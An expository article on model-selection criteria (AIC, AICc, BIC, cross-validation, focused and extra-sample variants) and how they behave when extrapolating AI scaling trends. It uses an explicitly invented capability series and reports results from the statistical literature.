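# Do simplicity penalties such as BIC and AIC help or hurt long-range forecasts of AI scaling trends?

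## The trends being forecast and the rules for choosing a curve

AI scaling trends are regular relations between the performance of AI systems and either the resources that go into them or calendar time. Companies, governments and researchers extend these trends to estimate what later systems will be able to do, and when. A forecaster usually fits several curves to a small set of past measurements, chooses one, and reads off its value at a later date or a larger scale. Statisticians call a prediction outside the range of the fitted data an extrapolation.

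Many forecasters choose between curves using a simplicity penalty, a rule that scores each curve on how well it fits the data and penalizes it for every parameter, or adjustable number, in its formula. The best-known penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A common alternative is cross-validation, which scores a curve on data points that the forecaster left out when fitting it. The preference for fewer parameters, unless extra ones improve the fit enough, is called parsimony. The theory behind these rules mostly concerns data similar to the data already collected, so a rule that works well on such data may not work for a forecast many years past the last data point.

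### Performance against resources, capability against time

In one kind of scaling trend, the horizontal axis shows a resource, which may be the computation used to train a model ("compute"), the quantity of training data, or the size of the model. The vertical axis usually shows loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, whatever the starting level. Loss (L) and compute (C) then follow a power law, L = a × C^(−b), with b about 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b log C, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

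The other kind of trend plots the capability of the best available models against the date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete, and the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line against the date. Only the vertical axis needs to be logarithmic, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. For both kinds of trend, a straight line fitted after taking logarithms is called a log-linear fit.

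Log axes are popular partly because the quantities span many orders of magnitude, and on an ordinary axis all but the last few points would lie flat along the bottom. A log axis also makes scatter that is proportional to the value, say 30% up or down, even along the whole line, which suits least squares. A straight line has only a slope and an intercept, so a dozen points are enough to estimate it tolerably well. The drawback is that a small gap on a log plot can represent a factor of ten.

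Forecasters have more control over the data for trends against resources than for trends against time. A laboratory can train twenty small models at sizes it chooses, then test the fitted line on a bigger one. A trend against time gains a point only when a company releases a notable model. The date also stands in for several causes, including spending, chips and better algorithms, so the trend can bend if investors cut funding, even when the relation between compute and loss stays the same.

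### One series, two forecasts

A short stretch of many curves looks straight on a log axis. Take an invented capability score that starts near 10 and that an evaluator measures every quarter for four years, giving 17 points. The best log-linear fit doubles every six months:

log₂ y = log₂ 10 + 2t

where t is the number of years since the first point. A second candidate adds a squared term:

log₂ y = log₂ 10 + 2t + 0.12 × [(t − 2)² − 1.5]

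This second curve is mildly superexponential, meaning it eventually outgrows any curve with a fixed doubling time. Its doubling time shrinks from about eight months at the start of the data to just under five at the end. The two candidates differ in functional form, the shape the forecaster assumes before fitting.

| Years since first point | Exponential fit | Superexponential fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
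| 0 | 10 | 12.3 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 160 | 141 | 0.88 |
| 4 (last data point) | 2,560 | 3,150 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 41,000 | 137,000 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 655,000 | 11.6 million | 18 |
| 10 | 10.5 million | 1.9 billion | 181 |

Within the range of the data, the exponential and superexponential curves never differ by more than 23%. Suppose the measured points scatter around the exponential by 0.44 doublings (root mean square), a factor of about 1.36, and around the superexponential by 0.41 doublings, a factor of about 1.33. The two fits would be hard to tell apart on a chart. By year ten, six years after the last measurement, they differ by a factor of more than 100, because the superexponential's extra term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. That square is 4 at the last data point and 64 at year ten.

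### Why fit alone cannot decide

The superexponential fits better, but a least-squares fit of it can never do worse than the exponential on the same data, because setting its coefficient of 0.12 to zero gives the exponential. A Carnegie Mellon lecture calls the resulting bias the optimism of the model, meaning the amount by which the mean squared error on the fitted data understates the true expected error. For a regression with p slopes and an intercept, the optimism is (2/n)σ²(p + 1), where n is the number of data points and σ² is the variance of the noise, so it increases with noise and extra parameters and decreases with more data.

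In the invented series, adding the squared term lowers the mean squared error by about 0.026 but raises the optimism by about 0.023, so correcting for optimism removes almost all of the improvement.

Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, showed the same effect on artificial time series. They generated data in which each value depended on the three values before it, then fitted models that used anywhere from one to fifteen earlier values. Each earlier value they added to the model reduced the error on the fitted data, but the error on new data was lowest with three.

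### AIC, AICc and BIC

The criteria start from the likelihood L, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a fitted model assigns to the observed data. For a curve with normally distributed noise, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of the squared misses. Better fits give lower values. With k for the number of parameters, the Akaike criterion is

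AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

and the forecaster keeps the model with the lowest score. Hirotugu Akaike built it to answer the question: which of these models would best predict a fresh set of data from the same source? Teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, are more specific about the fresh data, describing it as replicate data "from exactly the same conditions". For a trend against time, that means a second draw of the same four years.

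When n is small, AIC tends to let in too many parameters. The corrected version adds a further charge:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

AICc corrects AIC for samples that are small relative to the number of parameters. The correction shrinks towards zero as the sample size n grows.

Gideon Schwarz's criterion replaces the 2 in the penalty with the natural logarithm of n:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

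BIC is used to find the model that is most probable given the data, assuming all the candidates started out equally probable. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2018) makes the same distinction between two purposes. Estimation procedures, such as AIC, are meant to keep the loss of the final estimate small and do not require any candidate to be true. Identification procedures, such as BIC, are meant to recover the smallest true model and assume that at least one candidate is true.

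Practical advice in forecasting tends to favor AIC over BIC. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a paper on retail forecasting, recommends AICc on the grounds that AIC and AICc have a proven link to forecast error and BIC does not. That link applies to forecasts one step ahead.

For all three criteria, the analyst must compute the likelihoods in the same way and from the same data, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out. A forecaster who fits one curve to the score and another to its logarithm cannot simply compare the two AIC values. Dropping an awkward early point for only one candidate also makes the comparison invalid.

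### Cross-validation, with and without regard to time

Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no explicit penalty. The forecaster removes one point, fits the curve to the other n − 1, predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point in turn:

LOO = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)²

Here ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction for point i from a fit that excluded it, and other measures of error can replace the square. The procedure estimates how well a curve predicts a new point from the same source as the data used to fit it. In a series of 17 dates, 15 of the removed points have neighbours on both sides, so the procedure mostly tests how well a curve predicts points between known dates.

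Time series also break some of the assumptions behind this. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that a series' behaviour often changes over time and that neighbouring values depend on one another. For series whose behaviour changes, Arlot and Celisse regard validation in time order as the only reasonable approach in general.

Expanding-window validation follows that order. The forecaster fits the curve to the first m points, predicts the value h steps later, adds one point to the fitted data, and repeats until the series runs out:

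EW(h) = [1/(n − h − m + 1)] Σ (yₜ₊ₕ − ŷₜ₊ₕ|ₜ)², summed over t from m to n − h

where ŷₜ₊ₕ|ₜ is the forecast for time t + h from data up to time t. The question is which curve would have forecast best, at distance h, had someone used it at the time. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, illustrates the procedure on a series of 25 observations. The first forecast starts from observation 15 and covers the next three values, the last starts from observation 22, and the forecaster ends up with eight sets of errors. Some analysts drop the oldest point whenever they add a new one, which keeps the window at a fixed length. That can suit a long series, but a short one has no points to spare.

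Here h is the forecast distance, meaning how far the prediction lies past the last fitted point. A short series allows tests over only a narrow range of distances. If the first fit to the invented series must use at least eight points, the forecaster gets nine errors at a distance of one quarter, only two at two years, and none at six years, where the two curves differ by a factor of 181.

### How the penalties compare on short series

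BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC when ln n exceeds 2, which happens once there are at least 8 data points. BIC is therefore stricter in nearly every real application. How AICc compares depends on the number of parameters in the models as well as on n.

A straight line on a log axis has three parameters: the intercept, the slope and the variance of the noise. A line with one breakpoint, a date at which the slope changes, has five, because it adds that date and a second slope. The table gives the extra penalty for those two parameters.

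| Data points | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4.2 | 28 |
| 17 | 4 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 23 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 4 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |

At 17 points, AICc is the strictest of the three. It selects the broken line only if that line cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 36%, compared with 28% for BIC and 21% for AIC. Above about 23 points, BIC is stricter than AICc, and the gap widens as the sample grows. A forecaster who wants the most conservative criterion may therefore pick the wrong one if they ignore the sample size.

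AICc comparisons also depend on counting parameters the way the formula expects. Ding and colleagues write the correction with (d + 1)(d + 2) where the version above has k(k + 1). The two agree if k includes the noise variance and d leaves it out. At 17 points, an analyst who uses the k version but forgets the variance gets an extra penalty of 6.5 for the larger model instead of 7.6. The same mistake doesn't affect AIC or BIC comparisons, because it shifts both models' scores equally.

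The criteria disagree on the invented series. The superexponential has one more parameter than the exponential and improves the fit term, n ln(RSS/n), by about 2.4. AIC's penalty for the extra parameter is 2, so the superexponential scores better by 0.4. The penalty is 2.8 under BIC and 3.5 under AICc, so the exponential scores better by 0.4 and 1.1 respectively. These margins are so small that one more quarter of data could reverse any of them. Something similar happens in much longer records. *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (Hermansen, Hjort and Kjesbu, 2026) studies a yearly index of cod livers from 1859 to 2012. A standard test on the whole series indicated that it was stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The result was less clear when the researchers applied AIC repeatedly as the series unfolded, and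 a linear trend mattered for several long periods.

### What it means for a penalty to help

A simplicity penalty helps a forecast if the curve it selects has a smaller error at the distant point than the curve another method would have selected, and hurts if the error is larger. Because the forecasts span orders of magnitude, the sensible measure of error is the ratio of forecast to outcome, or equivalently the difference of their logarithms.

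Suppose the invented score is 50 million at year ten. The exponential, which BIC chose, is too low by a factor of 4.8, and the superexponential, which AIC chose, is too high by a factor of 38. BIC therefore did better than AIC or taking the best fit, and no differently from always drawing a straight line. It did worse than averaging the two forecasts on the log scale, which gives 141 million, too high by a factor of 2.8. If the score were a billion instead, AIC would have made the better choice. A claim that parsimony improves forecasts is incomplete without the alternative it is being compared with.

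Helping in this sense is different from finding the truer model. If progress really did accelerate for four years, as the superexponential describes, and then slowed in year five because chips ran short, the superexponential would be the true account of the data but quite possibly the worse guide to year ten. Even without such a change, the true model can forecast less accurately than a simpler one. In another experiment by Ding and colleagues, each value depended on the ten before it. With 100 or 500 data points, the true model did not predict best, because estimating so many coefficients added more error than omitting some terms would have. It predicted best only with 2,000 or 3,000 points, far more than any series of AI capabilities has.

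Hermansen and colleagues describe focused information criteria, which come closer to this meaning of help because they select a model for one stated quantity instead of for the data as a whole. A forecaster could choose the value at year ten as that quantity, but would still have only the first four years of data for selecting the model.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about a rule, since a poor rule can be lucky once. A fairer test applies each rule to many series and compares their average errors at the forecast distance that matters. One quarter after the last data point, the two invented curves differ by 34%, about the size of the ordinary scatter, so even many successful forecasts at that distance would be little help in deciding which curve to trust at year ten.

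## What AIC, BIC and cross-validation are proved to do

Most of what statisticians have proved about these rules applies as the number of data points, n, grows without limit. The results also depend on whether one of the candidate curves is true (the parametric setting) or the real process is more complicated than all of them (the nonparametric setting, also called misspecification).

A rule is consistent if its chance of choosing the smallest true model approaches 1 as n grows. It is asymptotically efficient if the curve it selects ends up predicting as well as the best candidate, judged by excess error, meaning the error beyond the noise that no curve could predict. It is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case error, across all the truths the analyst allows for, shrinks as fast as any method could make it shrink. Ding and colleagues set out which rule has which property, under standard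 conditions for regression and time-series models:

| Property | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent when a candidate is true | No | Yes |
| Efficient when a candidate is true | No | Yes |
| Efficient when no candidate is true | Yes | No |
| Minimax-rate optimal | Yes | No |

AIC's two failures arise when the list contains both a true curve and a larger curve that includes it as a special case.

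### Why BIC settles on a true model

Suppose the logarithm of a series follows a straight line plus noise, and a forecaster also tries adding a squared term. The squared term is unnecessary, but least squares will still give it a coefficient that improves the fit to the noise. When the number of points n is large, the resulting gain in 2 ln L follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable Z. The average gain is 1 however large n gets. BIC's penalty for the extra parameter is ln n, which keeps growing, so the chance that the gain exceeds the penalty falls towards zero.

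If the curvature is real, leaving it out worsens the fit by a roughly constant amount per data point. The gain from including it therefore grows in proportion to n, much faster than BIC's ln n penalty, so BIC eventually selects the model with curvature.

AIC charges 2 at every sample size. Its chance of keeping one superfluous parameter therefore levels off at

P(Z² > 2) = P(|Z| > 1.414) ≈ 0.157

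or about 16%, even with a million data points. For this choice AIC amounts to a significance test at the 16% level, while BIC is a test that becomes stricter as data accumulate.

The chi-squared approximation is rough for short series. If the noise is normal and independent, the t distribution gives the exact chance of adding a useless squared term to a straight line:

| Data points | AIC | AICc | BIC |
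|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 21% | 10% | 13% |
| 100 | 16% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 16% | 0.2% |

At 17 points BIC still makes this mistake about one time in eight, and AICc makes it less often.

BIC can also need a lot of data to detect real structure. In *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) drew artificial samples from populations with several overlapping groups and had each criterion estimate the number of groups, repeating each test 200 times. In one test with two groups, BIC found both in only half of the 100-point samples and nearly always reported a single group in the rest. AIC was right in 63% of those samples. With 1,000 points, BIC was right every time. AIC still reported too many groups in about 12% of samples with 10,000 points. In a harder test with three groups, BIC found all three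 in 7% of the 100-point samples and in all of the 1,000-point samples.

### When no candidate is true

In a nonparametric setting, the best candidate model usually gets larger as data accumulate, because more data make it possible to estimate weaker effects. AIC's penalty per parameter is constant, which lets the selected model grow at about the right rate. BIC's penalty per parameter rises with the sample size, so BIC leaves out terms that would have reduced the prediction error.

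Ding and colleagues measured the difference on artificial time series of 500 points, with 100 repetitions. They scored each rule by dividing the smallest excess error among the candidate models by the excess error of the model the rule selected, so a perfect score is 1. They also included the bridge criterion, a newer rule that penalizes extra parameters heavily in small models and more lightly in large ones.

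| True process | AIC | BIC | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value depends on the 3 before it | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| No candidate is true | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Each value depends on the 10 before it | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The third row shows the case described earlier, where 500 points are too few for the true model to predict best. BIC chose models that used 4 earlier values on average, and AIC chose models that used 7.

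These scores exaggerate the practical difference because they leave out the unavoidable noise. When the true process depends on two earlier values, a model that uses three has about 1.5 times the excess error, but almost the same total error once noise is included. So choosing a slightly oversized model usually adds little error to forecasts near the data.

Nguyen and Nguyen prove for their mixture models that, even when every candidate is wrong, both AIC and BIC eventually select a size whose best fit is as close to the truth as any candidate's. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log-likelihood from using the wrong distribution. Their result does not guarantee that the selected size is the smallest that comes this close.

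When two wrong models fit almost equally well, BIC can pick the one that predicts worse, even on new data like the old. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regression models whose difference in log-likelihood stays bounded as n grows, so the probability that BIC picks the model with fewer parameters approaches 1. In these pairs, however, the larger model predicts an independent copy of the data better. The examples do not show how often this happens.

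### How much data cross-validation must leave out

In large samples, leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC. The reason is easiest to see for a curve that is linear in its coefficients. The error at a left-out point i equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ. Here hᵢ is the point's leverage, which measures how strongly that point pulls the fitted curve towards itself. The leverages add up to p, the number of coefficients, so their average is p/n. If they are all equal, then

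LOO = (RSS/n) / (1 − p/n)²

n ln LOO ≈ n ln(RSS/n) + 2p

The last expression is AIC, apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate. With 17 data points the approximation is slightly off, and the penalty for a third coefficient is about 2.3 instead of 2.

Mervyn Stone proved a general version in 1977. Under regularity conditions, leave-one-out cross-validation becomes equivalent to AIC, or to Takeuchi's variant of AIC, which allows for misspecified models. Leave-one-out therefore shares AIC's fixed chance of overfitting when a simple model is true.

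Jun Shao showed in 1993 that leaving out a larger but fixed share of the data does not cure this. His 1997 results give the size of the implicit penalty, as Arlot and Celisse report. If the analyst fits each curve to nₜ of the n points and averages over all possible splits, the procedure behaves in large samples like a criterion that charges

1 + n/nₜ

per parameter, on the scale where AIC charges 2. Fitting to half the data gives a charge of 3. For consistency the charge must grow without limit, so nₜ must become a vanishing share of n while still growing itself. To match BIC's charge of ln n, an analyst would fit to about 9 points out of 17, 28 out of 100, or 1,200 out of 10,000.

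Fitting the candidates to a small share of the data helps identify the true model because an unnecessary parameter adds more error in a small fit. This widens the gap between the candidates' errors, and a large validation set measures that gap precisely. Statisticians call this the cross-validation paradox, since it seems odd to identify a model by fitting it to so little of the data. An analyst who cares only about prediction, and thinks no candidate is true, should instead fit to nearly all the data.

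Expanding-window validation can behave like either AIC or BIC. With forecasts one step ahead, a superfluous coefficient estimated from t points adds roughly σ²/t to the expected squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. If the forecasts run from early in the series to its end, these additions total about σ² ln n, which matches BIC's penalty. Ding and colleagues note that statisticians have proved this cumulative score consistent, but that it behaves like AIC if the first forecast starts so late that nearly all the data precede it. The starting date therefore sets the strength of the penalty. The σ² ln n total assumes that the regression's inputs stay within a stable range, whereas dates keep increasing.

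### Effects too small to detect and too large to ignore

In regression, no rule can have all the good properties in the first table. Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that a consistent rule cannot also be minimax-rate optimal.

*Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (Casella and Consonni, 2009) works through the simplest case, in which the data follow y = βx + noise and the analyst must decide whether to estimate β or set it to zero. If the noise has variance 1 and x² averages 1, estimating β adds 1 to the expected squared error summed over the n data points, and setting β to zero adds nβ². Estimating β therefore gives better predictions whenever nβ² is above 1.

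BIC, however, keeps the term only if n times the square of the estimated β exceeds ln n. If the true nβ² is between 1 and ln n, the effect is large enough to matter, but BIC will usually drop the term. The upper end of that range is 2.8 at 17 data points and 9.2 at 10,000, and it grows without limit as n increases. For AIC the range is always 1 to 2, so its worst-case loss stays within a fixed multiple of the best possible.

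Any consistent rule has the same problem as BIC. Its threshold must rise without limit to keep out superfluous parameters, and as it rises, the rule misses a wider range of real effects. Yang's proof uses an effect half as large as the threshold. With 10,000 data points, BIC misses such an effect about 94% of the time, and each omission adds 2.3 times as much squared error as estimating the term would have. Nguyen and Nguyen prove that the same conflict exists for mixtures of normal distributions.

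Casella and Consonni object that the proof depends on a contrived case, in which the true effect shrinks as n grows so that it stays just below the threshold. If the effect is larger by a modest factor, a consistent rule detects it almost every time and even beats the minimax rate. They call the values that cause the conflict pathological and show that the conflict disappears once those values are excluded.

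The objection has force as a point about limits, but it helps less when someone has a single short series and cannot rule out an effect of an awkward size. The squared term in the invented capability series is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. It would not be significant in any conventional test, yet including it multiplies the forecast for year ten by 181. Yang's theorem does not cover forecast errors of that kind, because it concerns error at the original data points, where the two invented curves lie close together.

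### Partial ways around the conflict

A selection method can be both consistent and asymptotically efficient. Efficiency is a weaker requirement than minimax-rate optimality, because it concerns one fixed truth as n grows, whereas minimax-rate optimality concerns the worst-case truth at each n. The bridge criterion is consistent when a candidate is true, and efficient whether or not one is. The method in *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) uses the data to judge which case applies, then chooses AIC or BIC accordingly, and is also efficient in both cases.

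van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, start from a different observation. Bayesian methods, of which BIC is an approximation, score each model on its whole record of predictions. A simple model often predicts better at first, because it has less to learn, and builds up a lead. When a more complex model begins to predict better, the Bayesian method keeps relying on the simple one until the complex model has made up all the lost ground.

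In their example, two models predict the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, one using the previous character and the other the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of some 40,000 bits of accumulated prediction error. Bayesian averaging did not move to the complex model until about character 310,000, so it followed the worse predictor for roughly 210,000 characters.

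The proposed remedy, the switch distribution, gives prior probability to sequences of models, such as "use the simple one up to a certain sample size and the complex one afterwards". In the example, it switched to the complex model almost as soon as that model started to predict better. It is provably consistent under fairly broad conditions, and it provably reaches the best possible rate in several nonparametric problems, including estimating a distribution with histograms.

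Yang's theorem still stands. Van Erven and colleagues add up the error over all sample sizes up to n with the truth held fixed, while Yang takes the worst truth at each sample size separately. Van Erven and colleagues suspect this difference explains how both results can hold, but they have not proved it. Their rate results also apply only to a weighted average of the models' predictions, not to a single selected model.

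The switching here happens because the amount of data available for estimating the models changes, while the source of the data stays the same. A forecaster with 17 points may be unable to tell whether the complex curve would start to predict better at 20 points or at 200.

### The winner's curse

The results so far barely cover the number of candidate models. *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* (Hansen 2010) shows why that number matters. A fitted curve matches the sample better than the best possible version of that curve would, and the difference is called overfit. Hansen proves that, in large samples, the fitted curve can be expected to do worse than the best version by the same amount on new data of the same size. With k parameters, the overfit and the expected shortfall each average k on the scale of 2 ln L, and AIC's penalty of 2k accounts for both.

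AIC's penalty corrects for the average overfit of a model chosen in advance. A model selected for having the best score tends to overfit more than average, because overfitting improves the score. Hansen illustrates this with up to 20 regression models, each using one useless variable. All have the same number of parameters, so AIC picks the one that fits best. On a scale where higher is better, the model picked from 20 had an average AIC score of −97.2 but averaged −104.9 on new data. A model picked at random would have scored about −101. The model with the worst AIC did best on new data.

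Testing more candidates also raises the chance of choosing an unnecessarily complicated curve. Suppose a forecaster tests ten useless, independent terms, one at a time, against a plain trend. With a large sample, at least one of them beats the trend on AIC 82% of the time. With BIC and 100 data points, the figure is about 30%. Trying a breakpoint at each of ten dates and keeping the best carries a similar risk, though a smaller one because neighbouring dates overlap.

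Hansen found the same pattern in real data. He fitted models of five US interest rates to the odd months from 1960 to 2008 and tested them on the even months, then did the reverse. AIC chose models with ten months of lags both times. The best models on the other half of the data used two months of lags and had log-likelihoods more than 150 units higher than AIC's choices. BIC chose two lags in one half and one in the other, and its log-likelihoods were much closer to the best. The test months lay between the fitted months, so extrapolation did not cause AIC's failure.

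He also took a simple forecasting model for each of nine well-known economic series and added whichever of 260 variables most improved the fit up to 1994. Forecasts for later years got worse for seven of the nine series. For the unemployment rate, the extra variable nearly halved the mean squared error in the fitted years, from 1.02 to 0.55, but more than doubled it afterwards, from 0.26 to 0.56.

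Cross-validation has the same problem as AIC. The selected model's validation score is too favorable because the analyst used that score to choose the model. As a remedy, Arlot and Celisse describe cross-validating the whole procedure, including model selection. Hansen prefers to average several models, or to shrink their coefficients, so that the forecast doesn't depend on a single lucky fit.

### What the guarantees assume

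The large-sample guarantees all require many data points, and more complex candidate models require more. According to Ding and colleagues, proofs for the classical criteria often require the number of parameters to be small compared with the square root of the number of data points. Series of AI capabilities usually have a dozen or two points. With 17 points, the square root is about 4, and a line with one breakpoint has five parameters.

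Dependence between neighbouring points in a time series also distorts standard cross-validation. If neighbours fall on the same side of the trend, a left-out point resembles the neighbours still used in the fit, and a curve that follows the noise looks better than it should. Arlot and Celisse report a proof that cross-validation overfits in this way when it sets the amount of smoothing for a curve. One remedy is to leave out the neighbours as well, but leaving out two on each side removes five points from a series of 17.

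Hansen's theorem, like AIC, also requires new data to come from the same source as the sample, but a forecaster extending an AI trend wants its value at a later date than any in the sample.

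## What changes when the prediction lies outside the data

AIC's penalty doesn't account for how far a forecast date lies outside the data or whether the assumed functional form still holds at that date, although the forecast's error depends on both.

### New outcomes at old dates

In a scaling trend, the input is the date or the amount of compute, and the outcome is the measured performance. Van Ommen's *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* distinguishes two kinds of prediction error. In-sample error is the error on new outcomes at the inputs already in the data. Extra-sample error is the error at whatever inputs the forecaster cares about. AIC estimates in-sample error, so it corrects for reusing the outcomes but not the inputs.

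The correction starts by splitting AIC's penalty into two equal parts, k for overfitting and k for the expected shortfall on new data. Only the shortfall depends on where the new outcomes lie.

Take a curve that is linear in its k coefficients, with independent noise of known variance σ². Let X be the matrix with one row per data point and one column per coefficient, and let x be the corresponding entries for the target date. Least squares estimates the coefficients with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the fitted value at the target has variance

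σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Dividing by σ² and multiplying by n puts this on the same scale as AIC, which sums over n data points:

κ = n xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

At a date already in the series, κ is n times that point's leverage, so it averages k over the old dates, and the total penalty is AIC's 2k. For any other target, the criterion becomes

XAIC = −2 ln L + k + κ

When the target is a single point, van Ommen calls the extra-sample version of AIC "focused AIC", or FAIC. Given the same data, FAIC can select one curve for predicting next year and a different one for predicting ten years ahead.

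If the noise variance is unknown, k and κ each increase by one. The small-sample version then adds (k + κ)(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which equals the AICc correction when κ = k.

The derivation assumes that the noise behaves the same way at the new inputs as at the old ones, and that every candidate model contains the true curve. The proof in van Ommen (2015), *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, uses the second assumption when it expands the log-likelihood around the true parameters. The first-order term vanishes at every possible input only if the candidate is correct everywhere.

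Even without extrapolation, AIC penalizes large models slightly too little. If the new inputs come at random from the same distribution as the old ones, each added term raises the average κ by at least 1, and usually by more. This bias disappears as n grows, but a single extreme target can make AIC badly wrong at any sample size.

### A line and a quadratic

Suppose the series has many evenly spaced dates, scaled so that the first is at x = −1 and the last at x = 1. The terms 1, √3 x and (√5/2)(3x² − 1) each have a mean square of 1 over these dates and are uncorrelated with one another. XᵀX is then n times the identity matrix, so κ is the sum of the squared terms:

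κ for a line = 1 + 3x²

κ for a quadratic = 1 + 3x² + (5/4)(3x² − 1)²

Over the data, these average 2 and 3, the numbers of coefficients. Beyond the data, the gap between them grows quickly. The last two columns of the table give the standard deviation of the fitted value, σ√(κ/n), for n = 17, in units of σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

| Target | κ, line | κ, quadratic | Std. dev., line | Std. dev., quadratic |
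|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data (x = 0) | 1 | 2.25 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Last data point (x = 1) | 4 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Half a data span later (x = 2) | 13 | 164 | 0.87 | 3.1 |
| One data span later (x = 3) | 28 | 873 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| One and a half spans later (x = 4) | 49 | 2,810 | 1.7 | 12.9 |

With exactly 17 dates, the figures at x = 3 are slightly lower, at 1.2 and 6.4. All these figures assume independent noise around a fixed curve. Both forecasts would be less certain if shocks accumulated from one date to the next, as in a random walk.

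The invented capability series covers four years, so year eight is at x = 3 and year ten is at x = 4. Its noise is about 0.45 doublings. At year ten, one standard deviation of the forecast is a factor of about 1.7 for the exponential and about 36 for the superexponential.

FAIC turns this uncertainty into a penalty. At x = 3, with known variance, the line's penalty is 2 + 28 = 30 and the quadratic's is 3 + 873 = 876. FAIC therefore selects the quadratic only if the squared term improves the fit by 846, which requires a coefficient 29 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.4 under AIC. With 17 noisy points, FAIC would choose the line for year eight almost regardless of the data.

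### How the corrected criteria performed

van Ommen tested the rules on artificial data with 100 points, whose inputs came from a standard normal distribution. The candidates were polynomials from degree 0, a constant, to degree 6. The truth was either the line x + 2 or the V-shaped absolute value of x. One version of XAIC used the same input distribution for the targets, and another assumed targets spread twice as widely. The table gives the average degree that each rule selected over 100 repetitions, using small-sample corrections for AIC, XAIC and FAIC.

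| Rule | Truth is a line | Truth is V-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.33 | 5.38 |
| BIC | 1.02 | 4.70 |
| XAIC, same spread of targets | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| XAIC, twice the spread | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| FAIC, target at x = 0 | 1.94 | 5.56 |
| FAIC, target at x = 4 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

When the truth was a line, BIC and Bayesian model averaging, which weights each candidate's prediction by that candidate's probability, predicted well because they strongly favored the line. FAIC predicted worse than AIC near the center, where it allowed more complicated curves, but its squared error averaged over the whole input distribution was one-twentieth of AIC's.

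When the true function was V-shaped, FAIC and XAIC could beat BIC and Bayesian averaging away from the centre, but their predictions there were still poor. At x = 4, FAIC typically chose something between a constant and a line. A constant fitted to these data predicts about 0.8 where the true value is 4, an error of ten noise standard deviations, but a high-degree polynomial can miss by even more.

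A further experiment used six explanatory variables and gave the targets the same mean and covariance as the fitted data, so the inputs changed only mildly. No rule had the lowest error in every setting. With 60 points and identical input distributions, BIC had a squared error of 0.0113, against 0.0119 for XAIC and 0.0125 for AIC. When the fitted data mixed a dense cluster with widely scattered points, FAIC had the lowest error among the selection rules, at 0.0133, against 0.0140 for BIC and 0.0156 for AIC. Averaging the candidates with weights based on each rule's scores reduced the squared error by 10% to 24% compared with selecting one, usually more than the differences between rules. Bayesian averaging matched the best of these weighted forecasts or was slightly worse.

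The focused information criterion, which also selects a model for one stated quantity, did worst in this experiment. Unlike FAIC, it estimates each candidate's bias at the target. It does this by comparing the candidate with the largest model available, whose prediction is erratic far from the data, so the bias estimate is unreliable there. When the true function was a line, this criterion chose more complicated polynomials at x = 4 than at x = 0.

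van Ommen doubts that BIC has a corresponding correction, because the probability that a model is true does not depend on where someone plans to use it. A Bayesian forecast does reflect distance in its spread. For a regression with known variance and a flat prior, the predictive variance is σ²(1 + κ/n). But a forecaster who reports only the average prediction discards that information.

### Correlated measurements

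van Ommen's formulas for regression treat the measurements as independent. A more general criterion comes from Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, who allow measurements to be correlated, as they are when researchers measure the same child repeatedly. Their correction uses the covariances among the old points, among the new points, and between the two. With independent noise of constant variance and a single target, it reduces to k + κ.

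The main simulation used measurements of 20, 100 or 200 subjects at times 1 to 10 to predict values at times 15 and 20. Two standard versions of AIC for such data, conditional AIC (meant for further measurements of the same subjects) and marginal AIC (meant for new subjects), underestimated the prediction error. The new criterion's estimates were centred on the true error, and it selected the best candidate model more often. Conditional AIC also selected well in large samples. With only 20 subjects, the new criterion performed noticeably worse when the covariances were estimated than when they were known.

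All the candidates in that simulation had the same straight-line time trend and differed only in their other explanatory variables. The result therefore supports the error estimate at a distant date, but it is not evidence that the criterion can choose the right shape of trend.

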